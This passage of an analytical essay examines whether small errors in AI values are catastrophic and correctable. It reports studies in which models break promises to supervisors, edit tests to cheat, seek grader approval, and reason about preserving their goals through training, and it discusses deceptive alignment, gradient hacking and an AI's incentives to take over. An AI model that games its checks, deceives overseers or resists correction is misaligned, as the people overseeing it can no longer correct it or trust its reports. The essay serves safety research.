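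For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, while log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in direct proportion to M explained only 57 percent. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the preference labels.

Aouad and his coauthors also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model, where the true scores of answers follow a bell curve:

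gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the limit stops rising, and more optimization risks making things worse. Optimizing twice as hard, as measured by K, therefore requires roughly squaring the amount of data.

A developer can also keep collecting feedback and retraining the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less than the one before.

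These results support the table's general pattern, that some optimization helps and too much hurts, but they are weak evidence about its last row. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a K of only about 8, and every answer comes from an ordinary language model, so there is no catastrophic option to find. The gold model is also a learned approximation of what people like, and it cannot reveal mistakes it shares with the proxy.

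Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change in behavior raises the proxy's score while lowering the true score. In 2022 they showed that if an agent can behave in any way, including at random, two reward functions that rank behavior differently are always hackable unless one is constant. Almost every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable, but the 2e bound shows that the damage may still be slight.

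In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, misspecified goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. They also note that most of the reward hacking described in earlier research was benign, and that people could usually fix the objective. If real environments meet the theorem's conditions, it supports the fragility thesis for very capable agents whose goals nobody changes.

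### Whether fragility would divide humans too

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, takes up the more general argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Two measures of value may agree closely on familiar options but diverge in the much larger space that an extreme optimizer searches. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure may then score no better on the right one than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the two measures diverge.

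He also quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, the value an AI created with it would fall rapidly as one began to mutate the specification. This claim covers small changes as well as missing pieces such as boredom, so it conflicts with Grace's view more directly than the 2009 examples do. But random changes to a compact program are a poor model of the errors in a neural network, which usually works about as well after small changes to its weights.

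In a later essay, Carlsmith defines value as fragile if, for any two agents with slightly different values, a future that one optimizes very intensely is worth little to the other. In the main version of his definition, these are the values each agent would hold after careful reflection. He treats it as a separate question whether people who start with different values would agree after reflecting. They might all converge on the same values even if value is fragile, in which case fragility would not put them in conflict.

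Carlsmith also asks how extreme the optimization has to be, and he leaves the question open. Even a mild effort to make paperclips produces little that people care about, but a paperclip maximizer's values differ from ours by more than a small error. He finds it much less clear what would happen with an AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had slightly wrong concepts of all three. If it pursued them mildly, it might behave much like an AI with the right concepts, though extreme optimization can break this similarity.

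If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, people should worry about one another as well as about AI. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with bliss inside a simulation, two of the futures Yudkowsky considered worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, share much with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person should distrust everyone else, and even their own future self after reading a book that changed their mind.

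Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans, if put in charge, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. He suggests that if value turns out not to be fragile across the differences between humans, this may be a clue to how much fragility matters for AI. He also thinks much of the problem comes from imagining a single agent that gains total power and optimizes as hard as it can. People have never had identical values, and they rely on checks and balances partly to prevent anyone from imposing their own values as a dictator.

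Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same differences between people. She expects humans to disagree somewhat even after a lot of reflection, and thinks one person might end up with different values depending on how the reflection went. She concludes that a future controlled by an AI whose values fell within the range of human values would be no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by other people. She adds that incentives can keep a wider range of values in line, since even particularly evil people mostly behave when it is in their interest. She expects this wider range to be smaller for more capable beings.

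This claim is about what the alternative to AI would be, and doesn't show that the resulting future would be good. Grace acknowledges that a future shaped by somebody else's values might be a huge loss compared with one shaped by your own. Fernandez suggested measuring the gap between two sets of values by comparing the universes they would produce, judged by one person's standards. Erdil expected the gap to be very large even between the two of them, and Fernandez agreed. If they are right, Grace's region includes futures that most people would find deeply disappointing, though perhaps no worse than they should have expected anyway.

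Jenner and Treutlein think that disagreements between people are mostly of the harmless kind that the 2e bound covers. Everyone would object to an AI that faked its sensor readings, if they knew about it. So an AI could agree with a person on more questions than that person's neighbors do and still be far more dangerous than any of them, because it approves of something no human would accept. For Grace's argument to work, an AI's values must be close to human values on average and also avoid errors of that kind.

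## Whether the error stays small and can be corrected

An AI that approves of faked sensor readings does lasting harm only if people fail to find and fix the flaw in time. In her second line of argument, Grace says that without a sudden takeover, the outcome depends on how fast people correct such flaws compared with how fast AI gains influence.

Her post gives no numbers, but a small model shows what the comparison involves. Suppose AI starts out making a share s of the world's important decisions. The share doubles at a steady rate until it reaches one half, and after that people can't change anything. Until then, people keep halving d, the distance between the AI's goals and human ones. Let r be the time AI's share takes to double, divided by the time people take to halve d. The fraction of the original d that remains at the end is

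(2s)^r

If AI starts with 1 percent of decisions and its share doubles as fast as people halve the error, 2 percent of the error remains. If AI's share doubles four times as fast as people halve the error, 38 percent remains. A critic can object that the error is not small at the start, or that people won't be able to keep halving it.

In 2022 Grace gave reasons to expect AI's influence to grow slowly. AI that improves AI is a feedback loop, but such loops can run at any speed. People with good AI tools may not fall far behind independent AI agents, and employers have reason to avoid systems whose values they can't check. If advanced AI did only a tiny part of the world's thinking for a long time, people would get practice at controlling its attempts to gain power. In one of her scenarios, it takes several decades before AI does most of the world's cognitive work, which looks slow after the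 progress since then.

Grace models correction on the way law and social pressure already restrain companies and politicians. Her 2022 essay extends the comparison by restating the standard argument for AI catastrophe with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly human ones, and a large company can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, we would expect corporations to take control of the future from humans. They cause real problems, but people do not generally think they will end the world, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much. She suggests that corporations may differ from AI because they are made of humans who can rein them in, because they are not smart enough, or because their goals are not coherent enough. Anyone who relies on such a difference should add it to the argument about AI.

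That demand is fair, but not hard to meet. A company that plans something terrible needs employees to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or tell the police. A company staffed by AI agents might not have this safeguard. Corporations show that powerful agents with imperfect goals need not be fatal, but that is reassuring about AI only while AI depends on people.

### Objections to the hope of correction

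One commenter on the 2019 post thought that today's checks work largely because no actor is far stronger than the others. No government has eliminated dissent, and no army has stopped terrorism. An actor more powerful than most of the others combined could escape these checks, even if it grew slowly, through steps that each seemed worth the risk. This objection concerns whether an error can be corrected, so it applies even to small errors. Grace thought the case for fragility assumed a sudden takeover, but this objection doesn't require one.

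Grace could answer that many AI systems might keep one another in check. Carlsmith says people often have this intuition, but he has not seen a strong argument for it. If several AIs with different goals divided up the universe, one might fill its part with paperclips and another with staples, and a person who values neither would gain nothing from the variety. He suspects that agents constantly having to deal with one another may lead to something healthier, but he can't say how this would improve the future for someone whose values none of the powerful agents share.

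Another commenter supposed that imperfect AI would be no worse than today's institutions, but worried that advanced AI may be the last good chance to get values right, so that any error left afterward would be permanent. The commenter called this "AI risk as the risk of missed opportunity". Grace had already suggested that a future with somewhat wrong values might still look like a wondrous utopia. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to compare the future with the present world or with the best one people could have had.

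Correction could also go wrong in a way that is hard to notice. An AI that influences people might push them toward simpler values that are easier to learn, and then adopt those values. The distance d would shrink because people's values had moved toward the AI's, so a falling d would not prove that anyone had corrected the AI.

One commenter objected that deceptive alignment could make the error large and hard to correct. The commenter accepted most of Grace's argument for systems that sincerely pursue a proxy, because training changes such a system when it behaves badly, which keeps its goals somewhere near the target. But if a system behaves well for strategic reasons, training has nothing to correct, and its real goals could be anything. It might also behave in ways that influence how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. The commenter added that a system could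 start with sincere, slightly wrong goals and become deceptive only after its release, perhaps because a competing AI provoked it.

In the model, d would start out large, as Grace accepts, and people would not be able to halve it. The objection applies only to deceptive systems, so its importance depends largely on how often training produces them.

Rohin Shah, who had argued that machine learning can learn good distance measures, was also hopeful that errors could be corrected. He agreed that freezing an AI's learned values and then making it much more capable would be reasonably likely to go badly, but he expected an AI to keep learning as it became more capable. He also preferred systems that try to help people, as a personal assistant does, to systems that guess human values and optimize them. Wentworth doubted that this approach avoids the central problem, because nobody knows how to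 formalize what it means to want something either.

Steve Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argued that people might be able to correct errors even after a fast takeoff. If they could build an AI that sufficiently understood and respected their desire for autonomy and control, it would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so they could still change course after it had become far more powerful than they are. If an AI had this property, called corrigibility, Grace's conclusion would hold even in the scenario that worried her most. Turner thought Byrnes's comment was underrated. He wrote that people would still be steering the future through a corrigible AI, so the future could go well even if Yudkowsky's thesis is true.

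Byrnes's argument depends on first building such an AI, and he did not show how. Yudkowsky also treats corrigibility as one of two main approaches to alignment, but he stresses that a corrigible AI would have to leave people in control even though most goals would give it a reason not to. The AI would also have to learn what counts as permission and as irreversible, and it could get those concepts slightly wrong. For example, it might think it had permission after misleading the person who gave it. Still, builders would have fewer concepts to get right in advance, and they could fix many other mistakes later.

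### What training has produced so far

Grace expects training on a lot of data to leave only mild errors. One reason to doubt this is emergent misalignment, in which further training (fine-tuning) on a narrow set of examples makes a model misbehave on a broad range of questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this broad damage by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and the test questions, which may help explain why the effect spreads.

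So a change in a small part of a model's training does not always produce a small change in its behavior. But the misbehavior was uneven, and the models' internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict which questions would get worse answers, so developers may be able to anticipate some of the damage. These experiments also begin with narrow training that turns out to be harmful, so they do not show how large the errors are when developers train a model on broad data and try to give it good values.

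Højmark and his colleagues studied a different kind of error, which can arise in reinforcement learning. There, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. One model might learn to do what its developers intend, and another to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

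To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, so the models had no example to imitate.

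Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could keep the promise, or break it to complete the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

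A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. Before turning to honesty, the researchers had applied the method to harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, which have no right answer and are quick to measure. For these they measured the gap in log-odds:

gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

R₁ is how often the model does something when it believes the grader favors it, and R₂ is how often it does the same thing when it believes the grader favors the opposite. By this measure, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in style also grew during training whenever the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of those three disagreed with each other and the grader was not involved, the gap changed comparatively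 little.

This is a problem for Grace's claim that d gets smaller with more data. Further training made these models more responsive to the grader, and more tasks of the same kind cannot separate the grader's approval from the developers' intentions if the two always match. The model may also have learned a different target that coincides with the intended one during training, which is a different kind of error from a missing value or a wrong weight.

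Yet the late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Whoever controls the grader therefore strongly influences the model, which fits Grace's view that incentives can constrain imperfect values. The difficulty comes when there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool. Højmark and colleagues also fear that training against bad behavior may teach such a model only what graders check, so that a correction appears to work but fails elsewhere.

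They found the same responsiveness in models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained them on coding tasks. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating version. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

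The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also gave wrong results when the researchers tried it on models with known loyalties. A model trained to please users still seemed to favor the grader slightly on three of four tests. The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from a deceptively aligned one, which would seek approval to protect some other goal.

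A model of the second kind would need to think about what training does to it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a language model reasoning this way. In tests that did not mention training, the model occasionally considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make it more likely in future, and it factored this into its decision. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

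In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. If it was right, protecting them could help keep d small. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them, which would make an early error much harder to correct. The transcripts show that a model can think of this without prompting, but not that any model has kept a bad goal through training this way.

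### Why an AI might try to take over

An AI's reasons to resist correction depend partly on what it expects people to do with the future. Carlsmith considers three roles that fragility might play in the case for AI risk. The most direct is that, if value is fragile, people will probably find little to like in the world an AI makes after taking over. This was Yudkowsky's original subject, but it does not explain why an AI would try to take over.

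That depends on the alternatives, which a simplified version of Carlsmith's framework can show. Let S be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one and N the value of the best peaceful alternative. If p is the chance of success, the AI has reason to try when

pS + (1 − p)F > N

Carlsmith also counts how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way. If we leave that out and set S to 1 and F to 0, the AI has reason to try whenever p is greater than N.

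Suppose first that takeover is extremely easy and many methods would work. Then p is almost 1, and the AI can probably find a method it doesn't object to. Even if a future run by people would give it 99 percent of what it wants, it has a reason to take over for the remaining 1 percent, so Carlsmith thinks fragility is irrelevant to this incentive. The argument could apply even to a very virtuous AI, unless it objected to takeover itself, for example as unfair to everyone else. One of Yudkowsky's approaches to alignment would end with an AI running the galaxies and refusing to let people stop it, though it would want exactly what people would want after reflection.

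If takeover is difficult, fragility matters a great deal because it also affects how an AI would value a human future. An AI with slightly different values might find a future optimized for human values nearly worthless, just as people would find one full of paperclips. If it rated the human future at 0.9, with its own ideal future at 1, it would need a better than 90 percent chance of success to risk a takeover. If it rated the human future at 0.05, a 6 percent chance would be enough. Fragility could make Grace's race harder to win even when d is small, by giving a fairly weak AI a reason to resist correction.

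Carlsmith gives several reasons why this might not happen. An AI that cares mostly about the near future may not mind what people do with the galaxies later. If a takeover requires many AI systems with different values, each can expect only a share of the gains. If that share were worth 0.2, the AI that rates the human future at 0.05 would need a better than 25 percent chance of success to prefer a takeover. People can also make the peaceful alternative more attractive by credibly committing to share power. If that raised its value to the AI from 0.05 to 0.5, even an AI that expected to keep all the gains would need a better than 50 percent chance.
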